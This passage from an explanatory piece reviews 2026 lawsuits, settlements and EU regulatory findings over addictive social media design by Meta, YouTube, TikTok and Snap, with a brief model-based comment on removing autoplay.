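In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta 70% responsible, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

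The plaintiff's lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The jurors were told to ignore the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects platforms from liability for what users post. A ranking formula affects people largely through the posts it selects, so a case argued this way can challenge autoplay more easily than the weight a formula gives to replies.

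The verdict is limited evidence that the platforms caused her illness. Her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, and the jurors were not unanimous. Meta pointed to her troubled home life, and YouTube said she watched its endless feed of short videos for an average of one minute a day. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (July 2026).

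Six million dollars is a small sum for these companies, but The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials over claims social media is hurting children?* reports more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California's courts. If each ended in the same award, which is unlikely, the total would be about $20 billion. Many may never reach a jury. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles case, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

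Settlements can require companies to change their products as well as pay money. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every American state and agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, value the deal at $17.1 billion, while The Standard reports up to $18 billion over ten years. Of this, $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) mentions daily screen-time limits among the changes expected of YouTube and TikTok. Common rules make a company that limits teenagers' use less likely to lose them to a rival.

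Changing a feature can help even if nobody knows how to measure what users value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, removing autoplay would make content less moreish. If moreishness fell from 0.75 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the user would view six items instead of eight, and her net benefit would rise from 2 to 4. A daily time limit is cruder, because it can interrupt a useful tutorial as easily as a session she already wants to end.

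The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being, and to offer at least one version of their feed that isn't based on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok disputed the finding, and a company can respond to such findings before the Commission makes a final decision.
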